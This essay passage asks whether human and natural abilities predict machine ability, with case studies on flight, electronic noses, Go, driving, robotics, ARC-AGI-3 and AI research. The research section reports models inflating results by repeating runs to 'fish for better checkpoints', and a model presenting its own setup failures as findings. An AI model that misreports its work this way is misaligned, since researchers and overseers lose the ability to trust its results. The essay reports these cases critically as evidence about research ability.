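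The human floor for prediction is low, so a machine that clears it has not achieved much. People write far better than they predict, and a model that only equalled them at prediction would write badly. To write text that Barnett and Besiroglu's ideal judge could not tell from a person's, a model has to bring its error close to E, and people's guesses have a much higher error.

The inequality P*(R) ≥ H holds for both next-word prediction and forecasting world events. Machines passed H in next-word prediction years ago and kept improving. In forecasting, H is 35 on Alexander's scale, and the inequality holds whether the best possible score is 36 or 85. Human ability gives no information about how far machines can surpass people, so anyone predicting how far they will has to study the task itself or watch the machines' scores after they pass ours.

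## Have engineers usually matched what evolution had already solved?

The inference from human ability to machine ability is a case of a broader inference that if nature can do something with ordinary matter, engineers with more raw resources should be able to do it too. Evolution solved many problems before people did, including flying, pumping blood and detecting faint smells, so we can check this inference against what engineers have achieved. They have often matched nature's performance, usually by using much more energy, but have failed for decades to match a few abilities.

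### Birds and aeroplanes

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) compares an imagined argument between an optimist and a sceptic about AI with the one they might have had about flying machines in the late 1800s. The optimist about flight thinks the key variable is an engine's power-to-weight ratio. Once engines beat bird muscle on this ratio, people should work out the remaining details within a few years. The sceptic replies that nobody knows the key variables or can explain how birds soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, and that evolution needed an enormous number of birds to produce these abilities.

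By the same reasoning, the AI optimist argues that once developers can train a network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AI should follow within a few years.

The optimist would have been right about flight. Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he looked up any figures. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data showing that engines improved steadily and that the first powered flight came at about the time they matched bird muscle in power-to-weight. Much about bird flight was still unexplained at the time. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. His data are limited because many engines of the period have no recorded power or weight, and the figure for muscle comes from a single species of bird.

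Samuel Langley's failure in 1903 shows that a good engine was not enough for flight. His engine weighed 1.5 kilograms per kilowatt (about 670 watts per kilogram), the best ratio in the world until 1906 according to Google Arts & Culture. The Wright brothers' engine gave 9.3 kilowatts under way and weighed 91 kilograms fully equipped, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, or about 100 watts per kilogram. The two weights may not include the same parts, but Langley clearly had the better engine. His last attempt failed on 8 December, and the Wrights flew nine days later.

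The curator Peter Jakab told Smithsonian Magazine that Langley had scaled up a small model without grasping how quickly structural loads grow with size. The pilot also had poor control of the aircraft. According to NASA's *Powered Aircraft*, even the Wrights did not solve all the problems with their own machine until 1905.

Langley's failure is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, because two teams came close to flying in the same month. But it shows that passing the threshold doesn't guarantee success for any particular team.

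### How surplus power helps

Kokotajlo agrees that extra power does not make a bad design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. But he claims that extra power makes a workable design easier to find, because more designs work.

Suppose an inventor tries designs at random, and one in 10,000 will fly with the engines of her day. She will need about 10,000 attempts on average. If a stronger engine lets one design in 100 fly, she will need about 100 attempts and much less understanding of the air. Similarly, developers who cannot find a good program for a network the size of the brain can try a network ten times larger and train it for ten times longer. Extra capacity can therefore make it easier to find a working algorithm, which the inequality P*(R) ≥ H does not establish. But the size of the benefit depends on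 how quickly the share of workable designs grows with capacity, and nobody knows that for minds.

Kokotajlo's own example of a crude design, a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, was flawed. He expected it to fly because its weight hung low, but later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft steady. He said the embarrassment made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI needs insights nobody has had yet.

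### Why evolved designs are intricate

Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, which sceptics often cite as a reason to expect slow progress, would look exactly the same even if all it took to match the brain were a simple network ten times its size. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and be harder to carry and to give birth to, so evolution favours a small brain with clever tricks. An animal with a childhood ten times as long would be more likely to be eaten before it reproduced, so some behaviour is better inherited as instinct. Such refinements require little extra from evolution, because it tests millions of animals anyway. Some of the brain's complexity may also make animals want to eat, mate and protect their young without making them any cleverer.

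A sceptic who names something that brains have and machines lack therefore also has to show that machines need it, and that engineers will not find it soon after machines are large enough and have had enough training.

Kokotajlo thinks sample efficiency is a good candidate. A machine that was slow to learn how to run a company would make expensive mistakes, and the world might have changed by the time it had learned the job. But he is not persuaded, because he suspects someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about birds' energy efficiency or their control of flight. Aeroplanes turned out not to need birds' energy efficiency, and control was easier than it looked.

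This refutes the argument from complexity alone. It does not show that the task is easy, because an organ that no simple machine could replace would also look intricate. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI, and he wanted someone to investigate whether it is typical of attempts to build something that nature already had.

### What it costs to match nature

Paul Christiano made an informal table comparing engineered devices with their biological counterparts. He estimated how much energy or mass each device needs to reach the same performance as its counterpart, rounded to powers of ten.

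| Engineered device and biological counterpart | Measure | Engineered device is |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel, plant | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Solar panel, plant | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Fuel made with electricity, fat made by the liver | Time to repay the energy spent on making the equipment | 100 times worse |
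| V100 chip, brain | Operations per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip, brain | Energy spent on making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor, eye | Performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Motors, muscles | Energy used to move | 100 times worse |

He concluded that engineered devices are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. The gap was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

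His estimate for the kidney shows how rough the method is. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which he averages to 170 watts. He did not know how much energy kidneys use, so he guessed half a watt from their share of the body's weight. Kidneys actually use about 6 watts, which reduces the gap from several hundredfold to about thirtyfold. The chip's score also depends on a guess about the brain's capacity.

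To compare manufacturing, Christiano converted prices into energy at five cents a kilowatt-hour. A $15,000 dialysis machine that serves 15 patients costs $1,000 per patient, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours. The fat and protein in a kidney contain about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. By this measure, each patient's share of the machine takes 100,000 times as much energy as a kidney, but the machine's price also covers patents and wages, so the true gap is smaller.

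AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared a butterfly and an albatross with nine flying machines by multiplying each one's mass by the distance it could travel on a joule of energy. The wandering albatross scored between 1.4 and 3.0. The best of the machines, a Boeing 747-400, scored between 0.39 and 0.83, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane scored about 0.04. To carry a kilogram the same distance, the Wright brothers' aeroplane needed roughly 50 times as much energy as an albatross, and the 747 needed about four times as much.

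The animals' advantage is much larger when the comparison ignores mass. A monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, according to *Flights of wonder*. The same energy moves a 747 about two millimetres, though the 747 carries several hundred passengers.

AI Impacts (2020) reversed its conclusion in an October 2022 update, after adding a solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr S, with a score of 111.7. That score is almost certainly far too high. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full charge of the batteries, but the drone recharged them from sunlight during the flight. The flight lasted about 62 days, so if the drone used one charge each night, its score falls to about 1.8, close to the albatross's. Counting the energy it used by day would lower the score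 further. The albatross's score is also too high, because it leaves out the energy the bird gets from the wind.

These losses do little to weaken the inference if the machine can use extra resources. A machine 1,000 times less efficient than the 20-watt brain would need 20 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $2 an hour, much less than most skilled workers charge. Cotra allowed for this kind of loss in her forecast by assuming that a machine would need about ten times as much computation as the brain.

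However, extra resources help only if the task leaves room for them. Christiano found an artificial heart that needed a 6-kilogram pump, while a natural heart weighs 0.3 kilograms. A patient can wheel the pump beside her but cannot have it inside her chest. The smallest drone he found was 40 millimetres across, compared with 0.15 millimetres for the smallest flying insect. The computer inside a small robot also has little room for extra resources.

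### Smelling as well as a dog

Dogs can detect some substances at a few parts per trillion, and they have about 800 working genes for smell receptors, compared with about 400 in people. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began trying to build an electronic version of a dog's nose in 1997. It spent 13 years and more than $60 million without matching the dogs, according to InsideHook's *Dogs Remain Man's Best Friend for Sniffing Out Bombs or Drugs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

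Engineers have often seemed close to matching trained dogs at detecting explosives. In about 2001, the Office of Naval Research's *E-Nose Noses Out Mines* said dogs had only "a slight advantage". *Explosive detection using high-volume vapor sampling and analysis by trained canines* (2004) described the performance of detectors as "rapidly approaching" that of trained dogs. In 2019 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, suggested that its detector could replace airport dogs in the not-too-distant future. It reported a sensitivity of 10 parts per quadrillion for one explosive (PNNL 2019).

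Dogs are still a primary means of screening air cargo in the United States, according to *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*. Roulaux, Vinke and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring ideal scent detection dog characteristics for successful professional deployment* that electronic noses are not yet considered equal to dogs.

Machines have matched dogs' sensitivity to at least some substances. In 2017, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built an instrument the size of a large dresser that could identify traces about as well as a dog, according to MIT Technology Review. PNNL (2025) describes a portable detector that picks up fentanyl at 6 parts per trillion within seconds.

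Besides detecting a known substance in a sample of air, a working dog has to walk through a building, follow a faint smell to its source and ignore everything else. It can also learn a new target quickly, an ability that no technical system can yet match, according to Becher, Schneider and colleagues (2026) in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability of Explosive Detection Dogs*. In their experiment, eight dogs searched six boxes for a tiny amount of TNT. Over more than 1,150 runs, petroleum or decane vapour in the boxes did not significantly reduce the dogs' success.

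Electronic noses cope less well with messy air. Their sensors drift over time, and *Smell with Genji* (2026) cites a large test in which a system's accuracy dropped markedly when it moved from recorded signals to live sniffing. SlashGear's *High-Tech 'E-Nose' Could Completely Change How We Determine Food Safety* reports that a 16-sensor nose from the University of California, Berkeley, recognises allergens and spoiled food with 92.6% accuracy but confuses hazelnuts with peanuts, and that nobody has tested its sensitivity on foods that give off several gases. If the two nuts produce the same sensor readings, more computing power will not help distinguish them.

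Published scores also look worse for machines, although they come from different tasks. Roulaux and colleagues cite studies in which dogs found 72 to 100% of targets and correctly ignored 91 to 99% of non-targets. In 52 studies that used electronic noses to diagnose cancer from breath, the corresponding ranges were 48 to 96% and 10 to 100%. Cancer may be a harder target, since another electronic nose scored 95% and 90% at detecting cannabis use from people's skin.

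Some engineers now build on the dog's sense of smell. A team including researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, fitted a commercial explosives detector with a 3D-printed model of a dog's nose that sniffs in and out, and improved its detection up to 18-fold. In Bengaluru, the company Dognosis still relies on live dogs to do the smelling, but fits them with sensors. Asianet Newsable's *Can Dogs Sniff Cancer?* describes how the company records a dog's breathing, brain activity and movements while it smells human samples, so that a program can learn to interpret its reactions.

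The history of artificial smell shows a weakness in forecasting from a single key variable. A forecaster who applied Kokotajlo's method to dogs would probably have chosen sensitivity, and would then have expected machines to replace dogs within a few years of 2017. But sensitivity was only one of several things the job required. Computing capacity could be a similarly incomplete measure for some things brains do.

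There may also have been less money than the headlines suggest. DARPA's $60 million comes to less than $5 million a year. The $19 billion in Popular Science's *After $19 Billion Spent Over Six Years, Pentagon Realizes the Best Bomb Detector Is a Dog* (2010) paid for every kind of work against roadside bombs, including drones and radio jammers. An electronic nose also has to compete with dogs, which already do the job. But suitable dogs are not easy to find (only 30% of those that enter Japan's training programme become drug detection dogs), so a machine that could replace them would have customers.

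### Which cases get counted

People readily think of flight because it succeeded so well, and they overlook most organs because nobody has tried to build a complete replacement. Christiano notes that many of the liver's functions are too poorly understood to copy, and that nobody invests in a device 100 times less efficient than an organ because it would often be useless as an implant. His table therefore mostly covers jobs where an inefficient machine is still useful.

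Suppose the body has 20 organs, and engineers attempt only the six that look easiest and match five of them. They have matched 83% of the organs they tried, but only 25% of all 20. The other 14 don't count as failures, since nobody has tried them, but the 83% is a poor guide to how engineers would do on them because they looked harder. Anyone applying that rate to the brain would have to argue that the brain resembles the organs engineers chose.

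A fairer sample would use problems chosen before anyone looked at the results. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposes 32, from jumping and stickiness to liver function and detecting chemicals in the air. For each, the survey would measure how long engineers took to reach half of nature's best performance, to match it, and to double it. AI Impacts has published its work on flight, but the survey as a whole has no results.

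Memory can also mislead in the other direction. The list includes lifting heavy things, travelling quickly and producing light, where cranes, trains and electric lamps overtook animals so long ago that hardly anyone thinks of them as contests with evolution. Dogs' noses attract attention partly because they still outperform machines.

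## Which human abilities have machines matched, and how long after gaining the capacity?

Picking cases from memory can make engineers look more or less capable than they are, so it is safer to set a selection rule before looking at the results. The table below includes seven tasks that a known machine has attempted and for which human performance is either measured or obvious (almost any adult can pick up a plate). This rule allows failures as well as successes, but it leaves out work that nobody has scored, such as comforting a friend.

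To estimate when machines gained the capacity, suppose a research group can spend $100,000 on a computer. In 2000, that bought about 10^11 FLOP/s, based on the price of a cluster the University of Kentucky built that year. Cheaper clusters raised the figure to about 10^12 in 2003, and graphics cards raised it to 10^13 by 2007 and 10^14 by 2011. Carlsmith prices Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s, at about $10,000. Around 2018, the group could therefore buy ten V100s and reach 10^15 FLOP/s, his middle estimate for the whole brain.

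The share of the brain for recognising objects, 0.01% to 0.1%, comes from Carlsmith's calculation for the visual cortex. The other shares are guesses.

| Task | Assumed share of the brain | Hardware affordable | People matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 0.01–0.1% | 2000–2003 | 2015 | 12–15 years |
| Transcribing telephone calls | 0.1–1% | 2003–2007 | 2017 | 10–14 years |
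| Go | 1–10% | 2007–2011 | 2016 | 5–9 years |
| Driving in certain cities, judged by injury crashes | 10–100% | 2011–2018 | About 2023 | 5–12 years |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | 100% | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years |
| Handling household objects | 10–100% | 2011–2018 | Not yet | 8–15 years so far |
| Open-ended research | 100% | 2018 | Not yet | 8 years so far |

All these numbers are rough, and the delays depend most on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the delay for recognising objects shrinks to between four and eight years. There would be no delay for the puzzles or for research, because supplying that much computing power takes about a dozen of the best 2026 chips, which cost far more than $100,000.

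The table also counts only the hardware needed to run a finished program, and training one takes much more. Measuring the delays for puzzles and research from around 2023, when the largest training runs passed the brain's lifetime compute, cuts both from eight years to about three.

### Photographs and telephone calls

The human score for object recognition comes mostly from one man. In the ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, practised on the categories, many of them breeds of dog, and then went through 1,500 test photographs. He got 5.1% wrong. A second volunteer, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. By December 2015, a Microsoft team had reduced its networks' error rate to 3.57%.

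One of those networks, ResNet-152, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a photograph, according to Carlsmith. Classifying ten photographs a second, roughly the pace people can manage, would take 10^11 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range for the brain. Training the network took about 10^19 FLOP. A $100,000 computer from 2003 could have done that in four months at its peak speed, or perhaps in a year or two, allowing for the time it would spend waiting for data.

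For most of the delay, engineers had enough capacity but lacked training data and part of the program. ImageNet's millions of labelled photographs appeared only in 2009, and networks with more than a hundred layers trained badly until 2015, when the Microsoft team added shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers.

People also kept an advantage on newly collected photographs, which the contest did not measure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new set by the same procedure as the original set, and the networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it.

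The date when machines matched people at transcribing speech depends on how carefully the people worked. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, while their own system got 5.8% wrong. A few months later, IBM researchers had several people transcribe the same calls with extra checking, and the human error fell to 5.1%. Microsoft's system matched that figure in August 2017, so the stricter standard delayed the match by ten months. The extra checking made a larger difference for calls between friends and relatives, which are messier. Human error on those calls fell from 11.3% to 6.8%, while IBM's system was still at 10.3%.

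### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and it is much harder to write a rule for judging who is ahead. Deep Blue's method therefore worked badly in Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine might beat a top professional without a handicap in about ten years. Less than two years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one.

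AlphaGo learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and then by playing against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the search could ignore most moves and stop long before the end of the game. For the match, AlphaGo ran on 48 of Google's own chips. Each could perform at most 92 trillion operations a second, for a combined peak of about 4 × 10^15, more than 40 times the largest allowance for Go in the table.

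Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017):

1. A single network starts with random numbers and plays against itself.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 possible continuations. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
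3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its first suggestion is closer to what the search chose, and its estimate of who was winning is closer to the result.
4. The improved network plays more games, and its searches improve in turn.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. It used only four chips to play.

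A person who played eight one-hour games a day would need about 1,700 years to play 4.9 million. The computation was less extravagant. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the training required about 1.6 × 10^12 evaluations by the network, at nearly 2 × 10^10 FLOP each. The total is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the middle estimate for a human lifetime. (Carlsmith notes that a larger version trained on 29 million games.)

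Capacity was an obstacle in Go, unlike with photographs. A $100,000 computer from 2007 was fast enough to run a program with 1% of the brain's capacity, but it would have needed about a century to train AlphaGo Zero. One from 2011 would have needed nearly ten years. Google could overcome this by spending far more. Gaining experience was not a problem, because a computer can play both sides of a Go game and the rules always determine who won.

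Even so, a machine that matches or beats people in ordinary play can have weaknesses that people can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that is stronger than any person. It found that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly encircling one of its groups. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to use this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. Because KataGo is far better than people in ordinary play, its average score there would not have revealed the weakness.

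### Driving

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company's researchers had already found a large reduction in December 2023, after 7.1 million miles, so the table gives that year.

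The company did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large to be luck over 270 million miles of driving. That is still too few miles to compare deaths. American drivers average about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to have only three or four in 270 million.

The human drivers in this comparison also include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In 2022 Waymo tested its software against a higher standard, a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and never looks away from danger. The model driver avoided 62.5% of simulated collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is weaker evidence than the record on the road because it depends on assumptions about how the ideal driver would react.

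Waymo's cars also get help from lidar and radar, which measure distances directly, and from staff, who can give advice when a car requests it in an unclear situation.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November the company had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

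None of this would change the 82%, because nobody was hurt. The measure is therefore part of the problem, since a good driver also does what a police officer wants.

The causes of the remaining failures are harder to identify. An engineer could show the car's recordings to a licensed driver and ask what she would do. If the driver sees at once that the road is closed, the cameras are good enough. The engineer could next run the same software with more computing power. If the car still drives into the closure, capacity isn't the problem either. That would leave the program or its experience. Experience is more likely to be lacking, because few recordings can exist of patrol cars holding back traffic on a freeway. If the mistakes disappear after training on a few hundred staged closures, the problem was lack of experience.

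### Hand skills

Robots have improved quickly at handling objects, but they are still far behind people. The best results of 2025 came from systems trained for particular jobs. That November, the company Physical Intelligence reported that one robot had made espresso for most of a day and another had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The robots had learned from demonstrations, human corrections and their own practice. On the hardest jobs, the corrections and practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. Each robot had trained for its job, whereas a person who has folded shirts can usually also pack a suitcase.

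By late 2026, general models could also control robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Fable 5.2 did better than most systems designed for robots.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a harder test, which appeared on 25 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine general models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then were tested in new rooms and lighting. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

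All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. The robot moved boxes by squeezing them between its palms, never by closing its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once despite having information that it was fragile.

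A machine's failure can be misleading, as an experiment on real robot arms shows. The AI model Astra had to stand three bottles upright, and it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve, the group running the experiment, then gave it new control software that let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts with the new software, with a median time of four minutes, and the average cost of the AI fell from $164 to $13. If the new software had made no difference, all five failures would have fallen in the same group of ten attempts only about 3% of the time.

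So the five failures came from the program connecting the model to the arms. But a person could stand up three bottles in perhaps ten seconds, so the improved version still took more than twenty times as long.

If a humanoid robot fails at doing laundry, having a person operate it by remote control would show whether the problem lies in its hands or its program. People can already do many chores by remotely operating robot arms, though usually slowly. This suggests that the robots' bodies can do more than their programs have them do, but the slowness suggests that the bodies are limiting too. The operator often has to judge by eye how hard the robot's fingers are gripping.

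Robots also have too little experience to learn from, since videos of people loading dishwashers do not record what their fingers feel. A lack of capacity seems the least likely cause, because the same companies use far more capacity to write software than any robot has needed.

### Puzzles that untrained people solve

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that the non-profit ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. People can solve every game, though the games come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal by trying things and then win in few moves.

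The Decoder reported that the best model scored 0.37% at the launch. The number was so low partly because the scoring squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves, so a machine that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. But the models did badly by any standard. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize (2026) in May, reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two newest models.

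GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. It used to be the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that one unlucky early choice could ruin a score under the old standard. The paper came out in April, before the May scores, so an easier baseline probably accounts for little of the jump.

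Astra's 99.9% score depended on what it could remember. In the standard version of the test, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. In the other version, Astra kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, which raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9% at the same level of effort. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that Astra could not learn a new game as people do, but most of the shortfall came from losing its earlier reasoning. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the version with memory seems the fairer comparison.

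The games are small, and their rules are fixed. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI. Models may also still lack a slower kind of learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of improving when they played the same complex board game repeatedly. That was before Astra, and such a result may not last, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about four months.

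### Open-ended research

AI has settled famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof. Among intellectual tasks, people are still most clearly ahead in research that can't be checked this way.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-invented method that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method produced essentially no improvement.

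Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best. Fable wrote in its log that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck typically moves a score by one point either way, the best of 20 identical runs will make the method look nearly two points better than it is.

In a later part of the test, Owen and Bye tried newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and they also gave Fable 5 the full text. None of the models matched the original result. Since they fell short even when the paper had supplied the idea, a lack of ideas cannot be the whole explanation.

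Another test gave more direct evidence about judgement. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and others gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. One agent's paper scored 2 on a six-point scale and the other's scored 1, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they dropped their most promising ideas within a day because of poor data, and they added caveats to weak findings when they should have started again.

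The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to work on. However, one agent stopped seven hours early, and each left more than half of its $3,000 budget for model calls unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and marked the results against the standards for human staff. The leading models met 65% of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher might make the same mistake but would be expected to notice it.

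*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the staff standard in the November round either, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. However, Epoch AI has partly handed over one job to models. It removed basic chart drawing from the October test because a model usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Agents do much better where a number defines success. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes agents that looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of a model and improved its score on all ten benchmarks used to measure it. Within six hours, their best method on average overtook what experienced researchers had proposed. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Prime Intellect found that the best agents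 did well with techniques similar to those already in the literature, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

The same pattern appears inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed alone at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They manage 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve its models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

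The models probably lack experience of making research choices and seeing the results. A model can practise programming millions of times with a checker to mark its work, but there is hardly any record of the choices made at each stage of thousands of research projects and how well they turned out. A company could test this explanation by assembling such a record and training models on it. If their judgement improved, lack of experience was the problem, and if it didn't, the learning method would be the most likely cause.

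The gap may be narrower than these tests suggest. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, which would be hard to explain if agents were useless at research. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and notes that the public report omits most of the evidence METR found convincing. An assistant can also double a team's pace without being able to replace any of its members.

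### What would count against the inference

If every failure could be blamed on a missing sensor or too few examples, the inference from human ability would be safe from any evidence. It needs a result that its defenders would accept as a refutation. A fair one would be a task that machines still do worse than people after decades of well-funded work by several independent teams, even though:

- the machines have far more computing power than the brain uses for the task, for training as well as for running, and adding more does not help;
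- skilled people can do the task using only the machine's sensors and moving parts;
- the machines have had at least as much relevant experience as a person, with feedback as good;
- the scoring treats people and machines alike.

No task in the table comes close to this. Robots lack recorded touch data, and companies have had enough training compute to attempt research for only about three years. Machines have trailed dogs at smell for nearly thirty years, which is long enough, but their sensors still confuse smells that a dog can tell apart.

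If a task did meet all four conditions, the program would have to be at fault. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether no suitable program existed or one was just very hard to find. An accurate emulation of a brain would help to answer this. If engineers copied every known process in a brain, connected the copy to an adequate body, and found that it still could not do what the original did, then the brain would be doing something that the program left out. Unlike a robot dropping plates, that failure would be evidence against the assumption that a computer can reproduce what the brain achieves.

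A delay is much weaker evidence than that, but it is still evidence, and it affects forecasts of dates far more than it affects the claim that a machine is possible. Suppose an engineer wonders whether robots will ever fold laundry as well as people. She gives a 5% chance that it is impossible. Otherwise she thinks it equally likely that the problem is easy, with a 20% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 3% chance. Fifteen years pass without success. An easy problem would have survived that long only 3.5% of the time, a hard one 63% of the time, and an impossible one always. Her probabilities change as follows:

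| | At the start | After 15 years of failure | After 50 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.5% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Hard | 47.5% | 82% | 67% |
| Impossible | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| Chance of success in the next year | 11% | 3% | 2% |

After 15 years of failure, she still thinks it 86% likely that such a robot is possible, down from 95%, but she has cut her estimate of the chance of seeing one in the next year by more than two-thirds. It would take about 75 years of failure for her to think the robot was probably impossible, and longer if she had allowed for problems with less than a 3% chance of being solved each year.
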